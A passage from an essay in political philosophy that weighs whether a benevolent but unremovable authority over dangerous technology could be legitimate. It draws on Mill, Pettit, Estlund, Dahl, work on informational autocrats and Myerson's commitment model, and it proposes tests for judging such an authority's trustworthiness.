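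The asteroid example is a good answer to the claim that emergencies must be sudden, but it does little to show that authoritarian rule is necessary. If the asteroid is decades away, there is time for many elections, and voters who saw the calculations might well choose to deflect it. Mittiga says he would prefer mass protest and citizens' assemblies with legal powers. Ellis, in *A Strange Defense of Climate Democracy*, also favours assemblies, and rejects the choice between today's democracies and dictatorship. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (Hafner-Burton et al., 2025) notes that fossil fuel interests can capture policy under either system, so taking power away from voters might not remove that obstacle.

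Mittiga's argument fits an engineered germ that could kill billions better than it fits climate change, because a single failure of control could cause those deaths. An authority that nobody can remove would still have to pass his test of necessity, and it would fail if removable governments could control the technology by guarding a few factories.

### What Mill thought people would lose

Supporters of rule by guardians have to show that everyone else loses little by having no say. John Stuart Mill denied that the loss is small. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he discussed the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. He first pointed out that the despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good, because he would need to supervise every office in every district with only twenty-four hours in a day.

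Mill then granted that such a person might exist, and asked what would happen to everyone else. He argued that few people think hard about questions they will never help to decide. People under such a ruler would look after their families and businesses, and perhaps study science, but they would lose interest in public affairs and eventually the ability to manage them. Their sympathies would shrink too, because people come to care about a country by doing things for it. Mill thought a good despot was worse than a bad one in an advanced country, because comfort weakens people's will to resist. In his view, the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans unable to rebel against Tiberius.

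Mill also considered a despot who allows a free press and elected councils but keeps the final say, much like the ruler whom people can criticize but not dismiss. Mill did not think this arrangement could last. Sooner or later most people would oppose some policy, and the despot would have to give way or suppress them. A despot who always gave way would become a constitutional monarch. Even while things went well, people would know that they were free only by the despot's permission and were "legally slaves, though of a prudent, or indulgent, master".

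His one exception was that a free people in extreme danger may appoint a temporary dictator, as the Athenians did with Solon, but only if the dictator uses the power to remove obstacles to freedom. A temporary authority over a dangerous technology might qualify if it helped countries reach the point where they no longer needed that authority.

History since Mill's time supports only part of his argument. South Koreans and Taiwanese lived for decades under authoritarian governments that educated them and made them richer, and in the 1980s they demanded democracy and got it. This fits his remark that real education makes people want to run their own affairs, but it counts against the idea that despotism must leave people passive.

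Mill's own exceptions also show how easily guardians can conclude that the people in their care are not yet ready to govern themselves. He worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which ruled millions of Indians without their votes, and he defended despotism over peoples he considered uncivilized as long as it aimed to improve them.

His argument is weakest against a narrow authority. If a world body banned only one germ, people would still run their schools, cities and national governments, and would get plenty of practice in public life. His argument would be stronger if the body controlled all advanced computing, because the body would then affect most of the decisions that citizens make together.

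### The kindly master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave may do as he likes all his life, but Pettit says he is still unfree, because he can do so only as long as the master lets him. Pettit calls this condition domination, and his objection to it does not depend on what happens to people's characters. People are free in Pettit's sense when nobody has the power to interfere with them at will, so that they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

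On this view, good aims and good results do not make a ruler's subjects free. Even a thousand years of benevolence would not, because it would still depend on the ruler's will, and the subjects need some control of their own. Pettit does not object to interference as such, so a harsh ban that people control through elections and courts need not dominate anyone. He gives the example of a drinker who hands a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. If the friend refuses to give it back tonight, the drinker is still in charge, because the friend is following the drinker's instructions.

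The philosopher Matthew Kramer thinks Pettit's view gives too much weight to the mere possibility of interference. He imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule the people living nearby but dislikes the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. If there is almost no chance that the giant will interfere, Kramer thinks the neighbours have lost almost no freedom. This is persuasive about the giant but less so about an authority with inspectors, because people who depend on its goodwill have reason to watch what they say. A biologist who needs a permit from the authority next year may decide not to publish a complaint about it this year, even if it would never have punished her.

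### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best does not give an authority the right to rule. He calls the belief that it does the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know which pills a patient should take, but may not force the patient to take them. Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but he argues that power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view among them. Reasonable people disagree about who the wise are, and any test for wisdom may contain the hidden biases of the people who wrote it.

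Estlund's own theory leaves some room for emergencies. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an uninjured passenger to help with the wounded. The passenger has never agreed to obey, but refusing would be wrong, so Estlund thinks a refusal doesn't free him from the attendant's authority. The same reasoning might give an emergency agency authority over people who never voted for it. But the attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends with it, so it would be hard to use this reasoning to justify a right to run an institution forever.

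Dahl rejected the claim that guardians would know better. He used nuclear weapons as his example because they seem to offer the best case for leaving decisions to experts. Few subjects are more complicated, and few mistakes could kill more people. He listed five questions that nuclear policy has to answer: whether a nuclear war can ever be right, whether it is acceptable to threaten one to prevent one, whether and when a country should use the weapons, what it may aim at, and when it would be better to surrender.

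Questions of nuclear policy are not purely technical. Dahl reported that in a 1962 war game run by the West German defence ministry, between 10 and 15 million people theoretically died, although the players had chosen only military targets. Experts can produce such a figure, but their training does not qualify them to judge whether anything would be worth that many lives. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made nuclear policy had special moral ability, and he suspected that their work might dull whatever ability they had. Even on factual questions, the experts relied partly on impressions, because nobody knew most of the relevant probabilities.

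French nuclear tests in Polynesia give some support to his suspicion. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, secrecy made it easier for the authorities to expose thousands of civilians to radiation. The officials may have sincerely believed that the tests were good for France.

Dahl did not think existing democracies handled the subject well either, admitting in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" for atomic energy (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). A writer quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* partly blames citizens for this, because many of them vote and leave everything else to politicians and experts. Dahl later suggested that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens could spend a year studying a single issue with expert help.

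His argument has less force where the moral question is easy. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be allowed to make a germ that could kill a billion people, so guardians who banned it would not be imposing strange values. People would start to disagree over the details, such as whether to allow research on the germ if it might also lead to a vaccine.

### An authority that harms nobody

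A hypothetical world body exists only to stop people from making a particular lethal germ. Its machines detect the work and disable the equipment. In a hundred years it has never injured anyone, lied or done anything beyond this task. People elect their own governments and may criticize the body as much as they like, but no voter, court or army can remove it.

Someone who judges rulers only by their results would have no complaint, and Persson and Savulescu would probably agree. In another 2012 paper, they imagined a "God Machine" that reads everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind just before a murder or similar crime, but otherwise leaves people free. They thought preventing such crimes could be worth losing the freedom to commit them. The world body is much less intrusive, since it neither reads nor changes people's minds.

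Plato would care whether the body understood germs and would continue to, and would not mind the absence of elections. Ophuls might welcome the body as a firm limit within which people could govern themselves. Jonas could accept it as a last resort, though he would regret that people had failed to restrain themselves.

Mittiga's answer depends on the alternatives. If a body that people could dismiss would stop the germ just as well, making this one permanent is unnecessary and so fails his test. If every removable body would eventually let the germ loose, safety comes first and a permanent one is legitimate for as long as the danger lasts. That could be forever, much longer than the emergencies he uses to make the idea sound familiar.

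Mill would find little damage to people's minds, because they still manage nearly all their public affairs. But he accepted absolute power only as a temporary measure, and a hundred years is a long time for a free people to depend on a ruler's goodwill. Popper would call the body a dictatorship, though one with power over very few matters.

On Pettit's account, there is little domination if the machines can physically do nothing except disable equipment for making the germ, because the body then has no power over the rest of anyone's life. But a body that can defeat every army probably has other abilities that it has chosen not to use. In that case everybody is living with a kindly master, even though it has behaved perfectly for a century. Kramer would reply that the danger is so small because the body has behaved perfectly for that long.

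Estlund could easily accept the ban, since almost any reasonable person could agree to it. He would object to the claim that being right about germs entitles the body to rule permanently. His flight attendant example supports the body's authority only while there is an emergency to deal with. Dahl would ask who decides about the vaccine research. If the body decides, it is making a moral choice for billions of people, however well it understands the biology.

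Suppose people could dismiss the body at a year's notice, as Pettit's drinker can ask for the key back. Pettit's objection would largely disappear, provided that ordinary people, and not only their governments, could actually use this power. But the germ would be somewhat more likely to escape, because voters might dismiss the body in a bad year with nothing ready to replace it. Someone who cares only about safety would therefore refuse the change. Anyone who accepts it must decide how much extra danger the power to dismiss is worth, even if the body's record is perfect.

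## How anyone could tell whether an authority is benevolent

The imaginary body that policed a single germ was easy to discuss because the example assumed it would behave well. People living under a real authority would have to guess its aims using only what it did and what it told them. The critics' last premise says, in part, that nobody could guess well enough to be safe.

It is hard to tell whether a ruler is benevolent because selfish rulers often have good reasons to act kindly. A new hospital costs a ruler little, wins support and makes rebellion less likely. A ruler who loved the people would build it too, so the people learn very little from the hospital about which kind of ruler they have.

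### What a kind act proves

Suppose people at first think a new authority is equally likely to be benevolent or self-serving. It then does something kind that 95 per cent of benevolent authorities and 90 per cent of self-serving ones would do. Out of 100 authorities of each kind, 185 would act this way, and 95 of those would be benevolent. The chance that this one is benevolent is therefore 95 / 185, or about 51 per cent, which is hardly more than the original 50 per cent.

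Now suppose the authority lets other people remove it, and would really leave if they told it to. If 80 per cent of benevolent authorities would do this but only 5 per cent of self-serving ones, the chance that it is benevolent rises to 80 / 85, or 94 per cent.

The difference comes from the ratio between the two percentages. In this example, submitting to dismissal is 16 times as common among benevolent authorities as among others, while the kind act is only 1.06 times as common. A sceptic who gave the authority a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent would raise that to 64 per cent after seeing it submit to dismissal, but only to 10.5 per cent after seeing the kind act.

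Ten kind acts would raise the chance that an authority is benevolent from 50 to 63 per cent if each were separate evidence. They usually aren't, because a wish to be popular could explain all ten. Bad behaviour is more informative. An authority that failed to do an easy kind act would have only a 33 per cent chance of being benevolent, and one that refused to accept dismissal would have a 17 per cent chance.

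These percentages are invented, since nobody has a sample of world authorities to study. The example also assumes that 20 per cent of benevolent authorities would refuse to be dismissed, perhaps because they fear that their successors would let a deadly germ escape, a reason that a self-serving authority would also give.

### Dictators who avoid looking like dictators

Many modern dictators have learned to look harmless. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) presents data on leaders who first took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five consecutive years. It uses more than 950 sources, such as human rights reports and truth commissions, to estimate how many people each government killed or jailed for political reasons.

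Of the leaders who took power in the 1980s, 62 per cent had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 per cent of those who took power in the 1970s to 16 per cent of those who took power in the 2000s. Human rights groups watch more closely than they used to, so the real fall may be larger.

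Guriev and Treisman call the newer type "informational autocrats". These rulers survive mainly by convincing people they are competent and public-spirited, an image that open violence would spoil. They still repress people, but they hide it better. Some have charged their opponents with stealing street art or hunting elk illegally. Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades, recalled telling the Chinese premier after the Tiananmen Square massacre how he had once ended a student sit-in by cutting off the water and electricity and telling the parents that dysentery was about to spread.

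Guriev and Treisman also counted words in public speeches by seven openly violent dictators, five informational autocrats and six democratic leaders. The table gives the percentage of words on each subject.

| Speakers | Violence | Economic performance | Public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly violent dictators | 1.41 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Informational autocrats | 0.51 | 2.28 | 0.58 |
| Democratic leaders | 0.65 | 1.87 | 0.32 |

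The informational autocrats sounded like democratic leaders and talked about public services even more, though that difference could be due to chance. The sample is small, at eighteen leaders, and Guriev and Treisman chose them partly because their speeches were available. Still, it shows that a ruler who talks constantly about hospitals and wages may be a dictator.

The image seems to work on much of the public. The Gallup World Poll asks about 1,000 people in each of more than 120 countries whether their media have a lot of freedom. University graduates and other people give the same answers where the press is free, but where it isn't, graduates are up to 8 percentage points less likely to believe that it is. Graduates also approve of their leaders more than other people do in established democracies, but less in autocracies. Those in autocracies might disapprove for reasons other than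 better information, but general unhappiness doesn't explain it, since they are more satisfied with their own lives than other people are.

*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) assumes, in a formal model, that citizens judge a ruler by their living standards, by propaganda, and by what well-informed people say in independent media. A ruler who controls the propaganda and silences the informed people leaves citizens with only their living standards to judge by.

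The decline in killing still matters, because life is much better under a ruler who has to look kind than under one who displays the heads of traitors. But the decline is evidence about the pressures on rulers and provides hardly any evidence about their aims.

### Reported growth and lights at night

People know whether they are better off, but they need statistics to know how the rest of the country is doing, and rulers can falsify statistics. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked official figures against satellite measurements of light at night. Places usually get brighter as their economies grow, and governments can hardly fake that light.

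Martinez compared 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. When night-time lights grew by the same amount in a democracy and an autocracy, the autocracy tended to report more economic growth. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. Over 21 years, an economy that had grown by 52 per cent would appear to have grown by 75 per cent.

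Autocracies might report more income per unit of light without exaggerating, for example because they have different industries. In an early draft, Martinez (2017) accounted for economic structure, cities, electrification and the quality of statistical offices, and the gap remained. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as before elections and in years of low growth.

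The best evidence for cheating is that the exaggeration appears in figures outsiders cannot check. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), Martinez explained that autocracies inflate their figures for public investment and government spending, but not their trade figures, which their trading partners also record. Democracies made up only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies of the period in official figures, but ten in his corrected figures.

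Chan used the same kind of satellite data and found that democracies also overstate growth, and that an overstatement of 1 per cent tends to precede a rise of about 0.5 per cent in support for the government. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* cites Greece's debt and Argentina's inflation as figures manipulated in relatively democratic countries. So elections alone do not keep a government honest about its record, and someone independent has to be able to check it.

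### Luck that looks like good government

Even accurate figures can mislead, because a country may do well by luck. Admirers of benevolent autocrats often point to Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and China. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, sorted 102 developing countries by how fast income per person grew from 1960 to 2008. In ten of them it grew by more than 4 per cent a year, and nine of those were autocracies.

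That is a weak argument for autocracy, because only 10 per cent of the 89 autocracies were great successes. One of the 13 democracies was also a great success, or 8 per cent, but 13 countries are too few to distinguish that rate from 10 per cent. In another ten countries, all autocracies, income per person shrank by more than half a per cent a year.

People hear much more about successful autocracies than failed ones. The New York Times published an average of about 42,000 articles mentioning each successful autocracy in those years, and fewer than 6,000 mentioning each failed one. China's size explains part of this gap, but readers would still get the impression that autocrats succeed more often than they do.

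Easterly then asked whether individual rulers deserve the credit. If gifted autocrats cause booms, growth should be fairly steady while each one rules and change when another takes over. In three of his four samples, growth varied more within autocrats' terms than between one autocrat and the next. He also simulated growth figures in which leaders made no difference, but kept the real dates on which power changed hands. In one sample, average growth under different autocrats had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3.3 percentage points, while chance alone produced 2.9 points in the simulation. The gap was similarly small in another sample but larger in the other two, where rulers may have mattered more.

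Autocrats probably do have some effect on economic growth. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes, and found that growth changed after autocrats died but not after democratic leaders did. Easterly replied that these effects fade, and that about two-thirds of a country's unusually high or low growth disappears over the next five years.

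Later work also suggests that people give autocrats too much credit. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much each leader contributed to growth, and concluded that a country's average growth during a leader's time in office is "largely useless" as a measure of this. *Against Benevolent Dictators* (2019) reports a study by Stephanie Rizio and Ahmed Skali of 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They found autocrats with above-average growth only as often as chance would predict, but found autocrats with below-average growth significantly more often than chance would predict.

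A ruler who did cause a boom might still be selfish. Easterly cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a dictator who expects to stay in power long has a selfish reason to make the country richer, since there will be more to take later.

An authority that prevents disasters would have an even less informative record. Suppose engineered germs would cause a pandemic in 1 per cent of years if nobody tried to stop them, and an agency created to do so goes ten years without a pandemic. Even a useless agency would have had a 90 per cent chance of that record. Someone who initially thought the agency equally likely to be perfectly effective or useless should now put the chance that it is perfectly effective at only 53 per cent. That small increase is evidence of the agency's competence and doesn't show whether it is benevolent.

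### Promises that a ruler cannot safely break

Words, kind acts and good results are weak evidence because self-serving rulers can produce all three. A costly signal is an act that is much harder for a dishonest person than for an honest one. Accepting dismissal is an example, because would-be tyrants would be giving up what they want most. Rulers can also bind themselves by arranging to be punished if they break a promise, so that people have less need to guess at their motives.

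*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) explains why even a selfish ruler might agree to this. In its model, a leader needs captains to win a battle for power, and promises them a share of the country's revenue afterwards. Once the leader has won and no enemy is in sight, paying the captains seems like a waste of money. The captains can foresee this and won't fight, so a leader who is free to cheat everyone has trouble raising an army.

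Myerson compares several ways of organizing the captains. An absolute ruler deals with each one separately, so a cheated captain can leave but the others never find out. A weak court brings the captains together, and if the ruler cheats one of them, none will fight for the ruler when the next challenger arrives. A strong court can immediately depose a ruler who cheats.

In Myerson's numerical example, the leader faces rivals who have 30 captains each. He can also recruit 30 if he has a strong court, but none if he has a weak court or no court. A ruler with a weak court could cheat everybody and keep all the revenue until the next challenge, which would be worth 360 units to him. Keeping his promises would be worth at most about 109 units, so nobody would believe them. In this model, a leader who wants to win power should therefore create a court that can remove him.

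The court in the model, however, protects the captains, not the peasants. The captains might welcome a ruler who robbed everyone else and shared the proceeds with them. So it matters a great deal whether the people who can punish a world authority answer to the people it governs.

The standard historical example is England after 1688. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, distinguish a ruler who chooses to behave responsibly from one whom institutions force to do so. They think the first kind of commitment rarely lasts, because sooner or later a war or a shortage of money makes cheating too tempting. In 1604–5, for example, James I borrowed £111,891 for one year, and he still owed £20,363 of it at the end of 1609.

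The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced his grandson, James II. From then on the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans, and Parliament represented the wealthy people likely to lend. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold by 1697. North and Weingast conclude that lenders trusted the new government because it could no longer easily cheat them.

Sussman and Yafeh (2002), in a reply with the same main title, *Constitutions and commitment*, doubt that the change had this effect. They show that British government debt stayed low for nearly a century, and that interest rates stayed fairly high for much of the eighteenth century, rising and falling with political instability and Dutch rates. In another version of the paper, they report that the extra interest lenders charged for risk even rose in the decades after the revolution.

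Both findings could be true. England was at war with France from 1689 to 1697 and badly needed money, so a tenfold rise from a low level shows that people would lend, but not that they felt safe doing so. The new rules may have made cheating harder straight away, while lenders took decades to be convinced. Similarly, even excellent safeguards on a new technology authority might not win much trust in time for an emergency.

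### Six tests for a technology agency

This evidence suggests six questions to ask about an authority:

1. Can people dismiss it?
2. Do outsiders check its information?
3. Does it obey its own ban?
4. How does it treat its critics?
5. Does it give up powers when the danger falls?
6. Would its rules hold under a worse successor?

They can be tried out on the Laboratory Agency, the imaginary treaty body that is allowed to close any laboratory in the world to stop engineered germs from escaping.

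The treaty lets a council of governments appoint the agency's director, and it could also let the council dismiss the director. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other powerful people access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers. A formal power of dismissal may therefore not be enough to restrain the director, which is another reason for member states to keep control of the agency's money and enforcement.

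A director's agreement to a vote they expect to win is also poor evidence of benevolence. If 80 per cent of benevolent directors and 75 per cent of self-serving ones would agree to such a vote, agreement raises a 50 per cent probability that the director is benevolent to only 52 per cent. Leaving office after losing a vote is much better evidence, but because the director has then gone, it mostly helps people to judge the institution.

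The satellite study suggests where to look for false information. The Laboratory Agency would report how many laboratories it had closed, how many germs it had seized and how many attacks it had prevented. Outsiders can count the closed laboratories and test a random sample of the germs. They can hardly check attacks that never happened, so they should expect exaggeration there. A well-meaning director would want these checks too, because dictators usually end up surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates and short of reliable information (Egorov and Sonin, 2024). According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the Soviet government executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked the results. Other statisticians then had reason to avoid giving Stalin bad news.

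Inspectors from rival countries could check whether the agency obeys its own ban by visiting its laboratories on the same terms as everyone else's. This works best if nobody, including the agency, may keep the banned germs, because a director who was building a weapon would call it vaccine research.

Counting jailed critics would miss the methods that informational autocrats prefer. The Laboratory Agency could punish a critic by delaying a permit or finding a fault in the ventilation. Outsiders could look for this by comparing similar laboratories. Suppose the agency refuses permits to 20 of 200 laboratories whose directors have never criticized it, and to 40 of 200 whose directors have. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 200 comparisons. This wouldn't prove revenge, because people who run unsafe laboratories may be more likely to complain about inspectors. An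 independent team could test that explanation by inspecting a sample from both groups without knowing which directors had criticized the agency.

If scientists developed a cheap vaccine against one of the germs, for example, the danger would fall, and the agency should stop closing laboratories for working on that germ. A benevolent director might reasonably wait a year or two to be sure the vaccine worked, so a short delay proves little. Giving up a power the agency never used also proves little, but giving up one that brings in money or influence is stronger evidence of benevolence.

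Asking about a worse successor means reading the rules with the most dangerous plausible successor in mind. For example, the director might have the power to suspend the council during an emergency and to decide what counts as one. Even if the current director never abuses this power, a worse successor could use it to rule alone. It also matters who can change the rules, since a ruler who can easily rewrite a rule is not really bound by it.

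This exercise is the best answer to the critics' claim that nobody can verify good intentions, because it doesn't require guessing the present director's motives. If the safeguards would hold against a bad director, people have much less need to know whether the present one is good.

### What people can find out before they grant the power

People can read the treaty before it takes effect to see who could dismiss the director, who would check the agency's information, and what a worse successor could do. They cannot be sure that everyone will follow it, but they can reject a treaty that gives the council no money, no officers and no right to see the evidence.

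The agency's conduct is harder to judge in advance. A few countries could let it inspect their laboratories for five years but keep for themselves the power to close those laboratories. They would see how the agency answered critics and whether it let outsiders into its own laboratories. They could also give it one minor power with an expiry date and see whether it lobbied to keep that power. Nobody could tell from this whether the agency would give up a major power, because it would not have one yet.

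A trial catches careless and impatient people, but a patient would-be tyrant would behave perfectly until it ended. If 90 per cent of self-serving directors and 95 per cent of benevolent ones would pass, passing would raise an initial 50 per cent chance that a director is benevolent to only 51 per cent. Countries would therefore do better to use the trial to test the agency's competence, and to rely on safeguards in case its motives are bad.

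### Why passing the tests may mean little later

North and Weingast mention that Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had expanded their operations and he had another source of money. A ruler's good conduct towards people he needs is poor evidence of how he will treat them when he no longer needs them.

Myerson's model makes a similar point with numbers. Let λ be the average number of challenges to the ruler each year, and let δ be the yearly rate at which the ruler discounts the future. A ruler with a weak court can credibly promise supporters less than this share of the revenue:

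λ / (δ + λ)

If δ is 0.05 and a challenger comes every five years on average (λ = 0.2), the limit is 80 per cent. With one challenger a century it is 17 per cent, and with one every thousand years it is 2 per cent. People can therefore rely less on a ruler's promises when challengers are rarer. A strong court avoids this limit because it can remove the ruler without waiting for a challenger. A worldwide authority might have no outside challengers, so its subjects would need something like a strong court even more than Myerson's captains do.

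A ruler's security in office also changes how officials behave. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that officials are reluctant to carry out illegal orders if they might be punished after the ruler loses power. The ruler may then prefer a legal policy that officials will carry out properly to an illegal one that they will quietly obstruct. If officials believe the ruler will never fall, they no longer fear punishment for obeying. A director whose character has not changed could therefore behave much worse after twenty years in office than after two.

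Directors also change and retire. Suppose people are 94 per cent confident in the agency when they give it power, but each year a good director has a 2 per cent chance of turning bad or being replaced by a bad one. If bad directors are never replaced by good ones and nobody learns anything new, that confidence should fall to 51 per cent after thirty years.

Repeating the tests could restore people's confidence, but an authority that no longer fears dismissal can keep the auditors out or choose them itself. A worldwide authority would also leave no emigrants beyond its reach who could safely describe what it was doing.
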